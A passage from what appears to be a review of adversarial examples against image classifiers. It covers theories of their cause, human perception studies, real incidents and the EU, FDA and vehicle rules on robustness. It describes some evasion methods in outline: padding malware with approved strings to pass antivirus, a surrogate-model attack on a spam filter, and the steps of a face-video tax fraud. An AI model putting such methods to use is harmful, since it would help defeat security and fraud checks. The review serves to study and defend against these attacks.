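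The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody knows how to control superposition in them or even measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's numbers from a small set of active features, on versions of ResNet-18. Reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a robust network may simply discard fine detail, which would leave less for the autoencoder to rebuild. Even in the toy models, superposition did not fully predict vulnerability. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest.

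Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper first posted in October 2025, studied toy models that classify. Each model squeezes its input x through a narrow layer, h = Wx, and scores each class c by w_c · h. To move an input from class j to class k, the best perturbation of a given Euclidean length points along

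Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

so the attacker changes each input in proportion to how far its direction in the narrow layer favours class k over class j. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. That is less impressive than it sounds. The model is linear, so the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

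The more informative result is that the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as separately trained models came to arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in attacks on image classifiers, mostly ones to which they had added a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not the only possible cause.

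Elimadi tried to connect this account to the one based on non-robust features in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026). He or she proposed that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. The test used the same kind of toy model, with 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) representing robust ones and 70 weak features (multiplied by 0.2) representing non-robust ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while the ordinary model dropped none at two of them.

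The match is exact, but the toy model's design makes it likely. A perturbation of fixed length can easily swamp a feature 30 times weaker than the others, and dropping that feature adds very little to the reconstruction error. The toy model also has no labels, so its weak features are not "useful" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, and Elimadi acknowledges that they are only an approximation. The two accounts are compatible, since one describes patterns in the data and the other describes how a network stores them, but nobody has shown the proposed causal chain in a real classifier.

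Features could still overlap in superposition even if most individual neurons turned out to have one main job, though interference on ordinary inputs might then be milder than the toy models imply. A neuron with one job for positive values and another for negative ones still holds two features in one dimension. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, vulnerability dipped when features shared space in opposite pairs like this. Some overlap is also unavoidable. ResNet-18, for example, assigns one of 1,000 ImageNet labels using 512 numbers, so the directions for the labels cannot all be at right angles. An attack may also activate combinations of features that ordinary inputs never do. Measuring interference in image classifiers while they are under attack would be a better test.

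### The size that a smooth fit needs

Networks may also be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n examples with partly random labels, but roughly n × d to fit them without its output changing sharply between nearby inputs, where d is the number of input dimensions. With p parameters, its steepest slope must be at least √(nd/p), ignoring constants and smaller factors.

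ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, with 150,528 numbers each, would require about 180 billion parameters. The real requirement is probably much lower, because neighbouring pixels are closely related and photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

The theorem gives a minimum, so it doesn't predict that a large network will be robust. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to find the smooth fit, even when one exists. In experiments, too, size alone was not enough. Howe and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size in text classifiers, and the commercial models that Nie and colleagues fooled are very large.

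### Whether people respond to the same changes

Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so researchers have to show people images designed to fool neural networks and see whether people's answers shift in the same direction as the networks' answers.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) first tested people on 48 "fooling" images, abstract patterns that AlexNet labelled as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. In the test, 200 people guessed which of two labels the machine had chosen, where one was its real answer and the other was taken at random from another image. They picked the machine's answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When people chose from all 48 labels, the machine's answer was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. Results were similar when the researchers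 asked people what label they would give the image themselves.

These patterns have no correct label, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The researchers also tested 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered to change a network's answer. For 73% of them, people picked the network's wrong answer more often than chance. But people could not choose the original digit, and the attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels, often in conspicuous places. The result therefore shows that people can guess the network's wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the changes made them misread the digit.

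Dujmović and colleagues challenged these findings with new experiments in 2020, arguing that the agreement between people and networks is weak and depends on the images chosen and the experiment's design. Zhou and Firestone's figures partly support this. A random alternative makes the first task easy, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. When the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel", the share of images on which people agreed with the machine more often than chance fell from 94% to 71%.

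Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used real photographs and much fainter changes. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its true class and the class the attack targeted. The perturbation was still large, changing pixel values by up to 32 out of 255. It raised people's error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same perturbation turned upside down, which has little effect on networks. The increase could be partly because the perturbation hid important details.

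The later experiments avoided that problem by giving people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of the same photograph. In the most convincing one, an attack had pushed each version towards a different wrong answer. For example, one version of a photograph of an omelette might be pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked 389 people which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. People chose the version that matched the attack slightly more often than chance, by about 5 to 7 percentage points on average over perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Because the preferred version changed with the question, people can't simply have been choosing the clearer picture.

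With perturbations of 2/255, people chose the matching version 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If people noticed the signal on some trials and guessed on the rest, 52% would mean that they noticed it on only 4% of trials, and the same calculation gives about 71% for the network. The effect on people was weak, but it was statistically reliable because so many people took part.

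A slight preference is also very different from a confident mistake. People made relatively few errors when they had to name what a single attacked photograph showed, even at 16/255, while networks often give the wrong label. The claim that networks have adversarial examples depends on people still reading the image correctly, so the human results don't weaken it.

The perturbations shifted people's choices towards the attack's target class, so they are not meaningless to people. This weakens the inference that networks process images entirely differently from people. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, but that networks give those patterns far more weight. Makino and colleagues found that networks relied on fine detail in mammograms that radiologists did not need, which is consistent with such a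 difference in weighting.

The comparison may still understate how vulnerable people are. Every perturbation in these experiments was in effect a transfer attack, made to fool networks and then tested on people, whose brains differ from networks far more than networks differ from one another. A perturbation designed with full knowledge of a person's visual system might work much better, but no experiment has tested one.

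## Whether real attackers use these methods

Most of the experiments so far limit how much the attacker may change an ordinary input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked whether real attackers have any reason to stay within such limits. They looked for a real system that an attacker would want to fool and could fool only with a change nobody would notice, but found no convincing example.

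In their own examples, attackers have much more freedom. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video heavily or film a television screen to get past copyright-matching software, because their viewers will tolerate it. Spammers write their messages from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. An impostor at a guarded entrance does have to look normal, but a good disguise is better than patterned glasses because it fools the guard as well as the camera.

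Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible attack may be easier to deny or stay useful for longer, but they don't think an attack has to be hard to see.

Every classifier gets some unmodified inputs wrong, so an attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it. If the classifier errs on a fraction e of unmodified inputs, an attacker who submits n of them has a 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ chance of getting at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model errs on 0.5% of images, so the attacker needs about 600 for a 95% chance. The leading adversarially trained model errs on 6.4%, so the attacker needs only 46. A defence against small changes can therefore help an attacker who is free to try different inputs.

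### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand.

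Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists blurring, cropping and misspelling among these tricks. A page with a blurred logo may count as an adversarial example in a loose sense, because someone altered it and people can still recognise the fraud, but nothing suggests that anyone computed the alteration to fool this detector.

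The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It would miss a strong attack, because the detector would accept the page with high confidence and the experts would never see it. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

They also explain why attackers might not use these methods. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block large-scale activity such as repeated queries. Few events reach the layer where deep learning matters most, and the system does not respond at once, so a spammer learns little from each attempt. Even in a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team relied only on its knowledge of phishing and needed 320 queries.

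### Eight "real-world" cases

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks. Most came from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Raff and colleagues excluded cases that lacked detailed independent references or relied on human effort alone, then added some well-known papers.

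| Case | Who was behind it | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software accepts altered malware | Security researchers | Yes, but with no limit on the change |
| Proofpoint spam filter accepts altered emails | Security researchers | Yes, but with no clear limit on the change |
| Sticker on a hat defeats face recognition | Researchers | Yes, as a visible patch |
| Added sound defeats a voice identity check | Researchers | Yes |
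| Fake videos pass a Chinese tax office's face check | Criminals | No |
| Face-recognition company leaves its files exposed | Security researchers found the leak | No |
| Queries used to copy a translation model | Researchers | No |
| Bing allegedly copies Google's search results | Google accused Microsoft, which denied it | No |

Six of the eight cases were researchers' work, one was a business dispute, and only the tax fraud was clearly a crime. None of the four that involved adversarial examples was malicious. However, the review doesn't measure how common misuse is, because it included only published cases and left out attacks that relied only on human effort, which are probably the most common kind.

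Raff and colleagues also ask how common attacks must be before a robust model is worth using. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model. If all errors are equally bad, the switch is worthwhile only when z is less than p × A. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

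The CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison lost an average of 7.92 points. By this formula, about one input in 12 would have to be an attack to justify that loss. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about one in 1,100. Both thresholds are too low, because the calculation assumes that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones and leaves out the extra cost of training.

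### Malware, spam and face recognition

Cylance's antivirus software included a list of features of approved programs, to prevent false alarms. Researchers could study the software because the company sold it to home users. They extracted the list and added strings from it to malicious files, which the software then labelled harmless even though they still did their damage. Spammers had long used the same trick, adding harmless words to their messages. Raff and colleagues point out that criminals can more easily use "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents and require no knowledge of the classifier.

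The Proofpoint case is closer to the methods in the research literature. The company's filter wrote its model's scores into the headers of emails. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a surrogate model on them. They then designed emails to fool the surrogate and used them against the real filter. This was a transfer attack on a commercial product, and the leaked scores made it possible. But the researchers did not attack the other parts of Proofpoint's detection system, so the case does not show that a spam campaign would have succeeded.

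The tax fraud caused real harm but did not use an adversarial example in the strict sense. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the fraud went as follows:

1. The group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market.
2. An app turned each photograph into a video of the face nodding, blinking and opening its mouth.
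3. A modified phone sent the video to the identity check in place of the camera's picture.
4. The group's shell company then issued fake tax invoices to clients.

The face in the video belonged to the person whose identity the group had stolen, so the system matched it correctly, but it wrongly accepted the video as a live person in front of the camera. The fraudsters didn't need a small perturbation because they controlled the whole input.

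Prosecutors valued the invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Raff and colleagues mistakenly describe roughly that sum as money the criminals obtained. The AI Vulnerability Database also files the case under "Adversarial Example" (AVID, 2023), so counting such entries would overstate how often criminals use the technique.

The tools for this kind of fraud are cheap. A 2023 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, listed black-market prices of $5 for a set of identity photographs, $300 for software and lessons in making the videos, and $250 for a modified device. The speakers also described two men who opened 76 fake accounts at a Chinese bank in 2019 by defeating its face recognition.

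In two more recent reports, attackers again presented a different face instead of slightly altering an accepted one. The OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes local government staff in Wenzhou who wore printed masks of absent colleagues to clock in for them. Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that MITRE published a case the same month in which face-swap software passed a remote identity check. That case was a test by iProov, a company that sells biometric checks, and not a crime.

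MITRE now grades each technique in its catalogue by how close it has come to real use, from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized". In the July 2026 release, MITRE grades attacks that use full access to a model as "Demonstrated" and direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions that override a language model's own, as "Realized". This fits the view that real attackers prefer simple methods, but the grades are not reliable enough to prove it. For example, MITRE grades deepfake phishing as only "Feasible" in the same release, although the entry cites a fraud that reportedly cost an engineering firm $25 million.

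### A hospital attack on paper

Kevin Eykholt, who led the work on stop sign stickers, later argued with colleagues that reviewers expect a new defence to withstand every attack anyone can think of, but accept new attacks without asking how someone would carry them out. Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. In the proposed attack, a doctor or nurse opens other records, chosen so that the system will not flag the one they want to see.

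The attack assumes full access to the detection model, which medical staff would not normally have. The attacker must also know who opened which records. With the complete access log, the attack hid the target access 77% of the time and the covering accesses 100% of the time. With 30% of the log, the rates fell to 70% and 25%, so the covering accesses would often raise an alarm.

An average week's log contained 82,498 accesses, so an attacker who needed to know even 30% of them would have to know about 24,750. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 accesses and have to work out about 24,600 more. The figure of 140 is probably too low, since staff may open a record more than once and see what colleagues do, but not by enough to close the gap. An IT worker might have the whole log, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that such an insider could bypass the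 detector altogether.

The researchers also measured how easily repeated queries can be detected. Square Attack fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average. A monitor that looked for near-identical queries detected the attack in 87 of the trials. Attackers can spread their queries among harmless ones or across several accounts, but this takes longer, and they have to guess how many past queries the monitor stores.

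### Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a computer network and alerts the network's managers to possible attacks. These systems face real, skilled attackers, so they would be a likely target if criminals used adversarial examples anywhere. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (ElShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) explains why adversarial examples are difficult to use against them.

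An outsider usually can't see an intrusion detector's output, because the alerts go to the network's managers. This rules out most attacks based on queries. The attacker also doesn't know which features the classifier uses. An image classifier takes in pixels, but an intrusion detector computes features such as the length of a connection, the number of packets (the small units in which data travels) and the time between them. The attacker can change only the packets, so they have to find changes that produce the desired features.

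Those features depend on one another. Suppose a computer sends 11 packets over 10 seconds, an average gap of one second. A gradient attack might change the duration to 12 seconds and the average gap to half a second. No sequence of 11 packets has both properties, so the attacker would have to send 25. That changes the packet count and probably the total amount of data, and either change could make the traffic look more suspicious.

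Attackers cannot control other features, such as how many packets the target computer sends back and when. Some features can only be 0 or 1, and a packet with a false length in its header may be rejected. The altered traffic must also remain harmful, and researchers have not checked this for many published attacks.

ElShehaby and Matrawy found that regularly retraining a detector on recent traffic could also weaken gradient attacks, even without adversarial training. They still consider three kinds of attack somewhat practical: making random changes, learning the detector's answers indirectly, and training a surrogate model on similar data. A company that buys a standard product may be more exposed than they suggest, since an attacker can buy the same product, as the Cylance case shows. ElShehaby and Matrawy reply that each customer sets up such a product differently.

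Laboratory tests can easily miss these obstacles. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same two researchers tested about 2,200 model configurations, giving the attacker full access and letting it alter the features directly. A small network with 30 features resisted attack better than larger, adversarially trained ones. The researchers partly credit a component that hides the gradient, but Athalye and colleagues found that hiding the gradient can make a weak defence look strong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how either kind of network would perform against a real intruder.

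### Why the lack of reports proves little

A successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) observes that people generally assume real failures of vehicle vision systems are accidental, and that it is still hard to tell afterwards whether someone caused them. This objection is weaker for fraud, where the victim may eventually notice missing money and investigators can question suspects, as they did in the tax case.

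Attackers also don't need gradients to make an adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one at each step. A gradient mainly helps an attacker choose which changes to try first. A file found by trial and error would still be an adversarial example, so showing that real attackers don't compute gradients doesn't show that they don't use adversarial examples.

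An attacker also doesn't always need access to the target, as Nie and colleagues showed with a transfer attack on commercial models. But transfer often fails elsewhere, as it did on most of the commercial cars. Raff and colleagues cite a test in which attackers with partial knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time.

Falling costs could change attackers' choices, and some attacks, such as Sultana and colleagues' rewriting of texts, are already cheap. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way to break in if companies improve only their ordinary security, and they advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to prepare first. But the cost matters relative to the alternatives, which are getting cheaper too. For example, a fraudulent doctor with a motive to perturb a scan can now generate a fake one instead.

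### Data that would settle the matter

Better incident reports would help. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a standard form that asks which security measures a system had, whether anyone got round them and how. One sample answer describes an attacker who altered an input until it passed the check. Such answers would separate deliberate evasion from ordinary error, but investigators would need more to identify an adversarial example:

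- the exact file or signal that the classifier received, and the unaltered original if there was one;
- the version of the model that made the mistake, and its output;
- a log of earlier, similar queries;
- any software that the police seized from the attacker.

With the first two, investigators could apply thousands of random changes of the same size to the original. If almost none of them fooled the model, the attacker probably searched for the one that did.

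Companies would also have to check unreported inputs to estimate how common such attacks are. Raff and colleagues recommend having people relabel a random sample of a model's decisions. If a check of 10,000 inputs finds no attacks, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, provided the checkers would recognise an attack. At that rate, a service handling 100 million inputs a day could still receive up to 30,000 attacks daily. Companies would learn more by concentrating on inputs where an attacker has something to gain, such as files that passed soon after the system rejected a nearly identical version.

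## What the results imply for reliability in safety-critical use

Before a hospital or carmaker relies on a classifier, it needs to know how often the classifier will fail in ordinary work. Engineers set this out in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. For a classifier, the central figure is a weighted sum:

overall error rate = Σ (share of inputs from condition c) × (error rate in condition c)

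Suppose a sign reader misreads 0.1% of signs in clear weather, 1% in rain and 20% in fog, and these conditions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of driving. (These figures are invented.) The overall error rate is 0.38%, and fog accounts for more than half of it. An adversarial example proves that at least one failing input exists, but it doesn't show the error rate in any of these conditions, so an engineer can't use it to calculate the overall rate.

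To show by ordinary testing, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure. Testing with adversarial attacks would be a shortcut if the models that resist them also proved more reliable in rain, on new cameras or in new hospitals.

### From random errors to the nearest error

The clearest mathematical link between the two kinds of error comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose the wrong answers fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, and the original image lies at distance d from it. Now add random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part follows a bell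 curve with standard deviation σ, however many colour values the image has. The error rate in noise is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier for randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this gives the distance of about 0.23 from the earlier example, compared with a length of about 39 for the noise itself. A modest average error in noise thus implies a worst case that is very close.

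The reliability claim needs the opposite inference, from a close error to a high error rate. Suppose an attack finds that the boundary is 0.23 from a photograph. The same formula then gives these error rates:

| Noise σ (scale 0 to 1) | About how many steps of 255 | Share of noisy copies misread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 51 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 13 | about 2 in a million |
| 0.02 | 5 | less than 1 in 10³⁰ |

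A classifier with a known adversarial example may have a serious problem when used with a very noisy camera but make practically no errors with a good one. The distance to the nearest error is therefore of little use to a safety engineer who doesn't know how much noise to expect.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula was a good approximation for several classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one test, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula put the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance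 of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the attack accepted any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, so a prediction based on one wrong label can miss much closer errors.

A theorem supports part of this argument without assuming a flat boundary. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, where μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and a defender can move errors beyond it only by reducing the error rate in noise. But the theorem doesn't give a minimum error rate in noise for a network that has an error close to the image. An attack may find a tiny misclassified region near the image even though random noise almost never lands there.

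A safety case also has to cover conditions other than noise. Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues on 15 kinds of artificial corruption. It did better than an ordinary network on noise and blur, but much worse on fog and changes in contrast. Under the strongest contrast change, it labelled 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. In the sign-reader example, where fog causes most of the errors, a defence with this side effect could make the system less safe. Certified radii don't solve this either, because fog changes an image by far more than they cover.

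One result is better evidence of unreliability than most attacks. An ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images labelled 57% of photographs correctly under heavy noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% on published copies of the noisy photographs that had been saved as JPEG files, although people could hardly see the difference between the two versions. Nobody had searched for a change that would fool the network, and saving a picture as a JPEG is routine.

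### Whether resistance to attack predicts resistance to natural change

A natural shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data without anyone having edited the images. The cause may be a different camera, new surroundings or another group of patients. The largest early comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), covered 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions.

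They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, since a better classifier usually does better on new photographs too. They plotted ordinary models' accuracy on the original test photographs against their accuracy on a new set, and fitted a curve β. They then defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the original set)

A model with ρ = 0 does as well on the new photographs as its original score predicts. Most methods designed to make models robust left ρ close to zero on natural shifts.

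Some of the same researchers had helped collect one of the new sets, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure for ImageNet's original test set. Across models with special defences or extra training data, resistance to PGD attacks had practically no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). The correlation for resistance to artificial corruptions, such as blur and simulated snow, was 0.24. Training on larger and more varied collections helped more often, but the best result, from a model trained on 300 million photographs, narrowed the drop in accuracy only from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and another model trained on the same photographs gained nothing.

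Adversarial training helped with some natural changes. When Taori and colleagues counted only the worst answer from each run of nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points more than expected from their accuracy on single frames. Ordinary versions of the same network design still scored 8.5 points higher on average, because they started from a higher accuracy. On artistic renditions of ImageNet subjects, one adversarially trained model beat its undefended counterpart by 5.7 points. Resistance to attacks is therefore linked to reliability under some kinds of natural change, but a buyer couldn't rely on an attack test to rank models for general use.

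Newer models show much the same pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 models and found no statistically significant correlation between resistance to attack and resistance to corruptions or to changes in picture style, such as sketches. It also compared 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary versions. The last three rows of the table give accuracy as a share of each model's accuracy on unaltered photographs.

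| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 82% | 74% |
| Share kept under attack | 12% | 52% |
| Share kept under corruptions | 66% | 62% |
| Share kept with new styles of picture | 60% | 63% |

The adversarially trained models were right on about 47% of the pictures in new styles, compared with 49% for the ordinary ones. The last row shows them keeping a slightly larger share of their accuracy (63% against 60%), but they started from a lower accuracy (74% against 82%). Under corruptions the gap was wider, at about 46% against 54%. Robustness to attacks can also rise while robustness to new styles falls. A different training recipe, which used no attacks, raised the share kept under attack from 12% to 47% but lowered the share kept with new styles from 52% to 31%.

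A defence against one visible disturbance may also fail against another. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks could then handle masks of other shapes, but not masks in new colours.

### Scanners and hospitals

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to adversarial training. The researchers trained networks on five collections of small medical images, both ordinarily and with attacks of up to 4/255, then tested them on clean images and on images with artificial blur, noise, compression and similar faults. The scores below are averages over classes, so common diagnoses don't dominate them.

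| Images | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Corrupted, ordinary | Corrupted, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Eye scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training helped on corrupted images in four of the five collections. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to fragile patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues described, which are useful on clean images but do not survive corruption.

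Whether a hospital should use adversarial training depends on how often its images are corrupted. For tissue samples, adversarial training lowers the score by 12.47 points on clean images and raises it by 20.89 on corrupted ones, so it helps overall only if more than about 37% of images are corrupted. For eye scans, the threshold is about 24%. A laboratory with well-maintained equipment would probably be better off with the ordinary model. The experiments used images only 32 pixels wide and included none from a different hospital. They also didn't include training directly on corrupted images, which might have achieved the same gain with a smaller loss on clean ones.

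Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, show that a real change of equipment can affect a classifier's decisions. They ran Google's mammography system on 115,973 past screenings from five British services. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one manufacturer's older machine for further tests, compared with 10.9% of those scanned on the same manufacturer's newer machine.

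The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites in London without letting it influence care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016, and by 2023 that threshold was too low. At the two services that ran the sites, the system would initially have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

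The system could still tell cancers from healthy tissue, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new data. Its decision threshold was wrong, and correcting it required local data but no retraining. However, only 73 of the 9,266 women in the live test had cancers that screening detected. A service can notice within weeks that it is recalling too many women, but may need much longer to notice that it is missing more cancers.

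Kelly and colleagues did not attack their system, so their study can't show whether a model that resists attack would have needed less adjustment. The link between resistance to attack and reliability at new hospitals or on new machines is largely untested.

### A trial of ordinary use

A classifier that can fail under attack can still produce good results in practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first scored the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, all with the help of the software's findings (*AI software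 as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant. The rate of cancers found between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it does not show whether the rate was lower.

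The trial did not test attacks, so it provides no evidence that Transpara would withstand altered scans. Zhou and colleagues fooled a different mammography model in the laboratory, and we can infer little from that about how many cancers a Swedish screening programme will miss. The trial is far better evidence of the number missed, because it counted failures among the women the programme serves.

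It also measured radiologists and software together. The radiologists may have corrected many of the software's mistakes, so the results don't transfer to a clinic that uses the software alone. They may not fully transfer to new scanners either, given what happened to Google's system in London.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and some uses in hiring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, and requires measures against adversarial examples "where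 appropriate".

The EU AI Act uses "robustness" to mean resistance to accidental problems and treats resistance to adversarial examples as part of cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that in machine learning, "robustness" usually covers both. A developer who reports only accuracy under adversarial attack would therefore leave the Act's robustness requirement largely unaddressed.

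They also identify several difficulties:

- The Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. A system might compensate for a weak classifier with other checks, or misuse a strong one.
- Article 15 gives no perturbation budget, attack or minimum score. Technical standards have to supply the details, and the Commission originally asked for them by 30 April 2025.
- A certificate under the EU's older Cybersecurity Act can count towards Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, but that law covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. The boundary between the two requirements is therefore unclear.

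An amendment postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The rules may change again before then. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could later add specific rules for these devices. Cars are already largely outside Article 15 because separate vehicle-safety laws govern them.

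In the United States, the 2025 taxonomy from NIST gives engineers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled medical devices lists deliberately altered inputs among the cybersecurity threats that manufacturers should consider. It also recommends plans for monitoring a device's performance after release.

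Vehicle rules separate unintended failures from attacks, much as the AI Act does. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when sensors and software work as designed but can't handle a situation, such as strong glare. Cyberattacks fall under other rules, including UN Regulation 155, which requires carmakers to run an audited system for managing cybersecurity risks. None of these documents sets a minimum robust accuracy, so a carmaker can't satisfy them just by citing its rank on a leaderboard such as RobustBench.

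### Safeguards around the classifier

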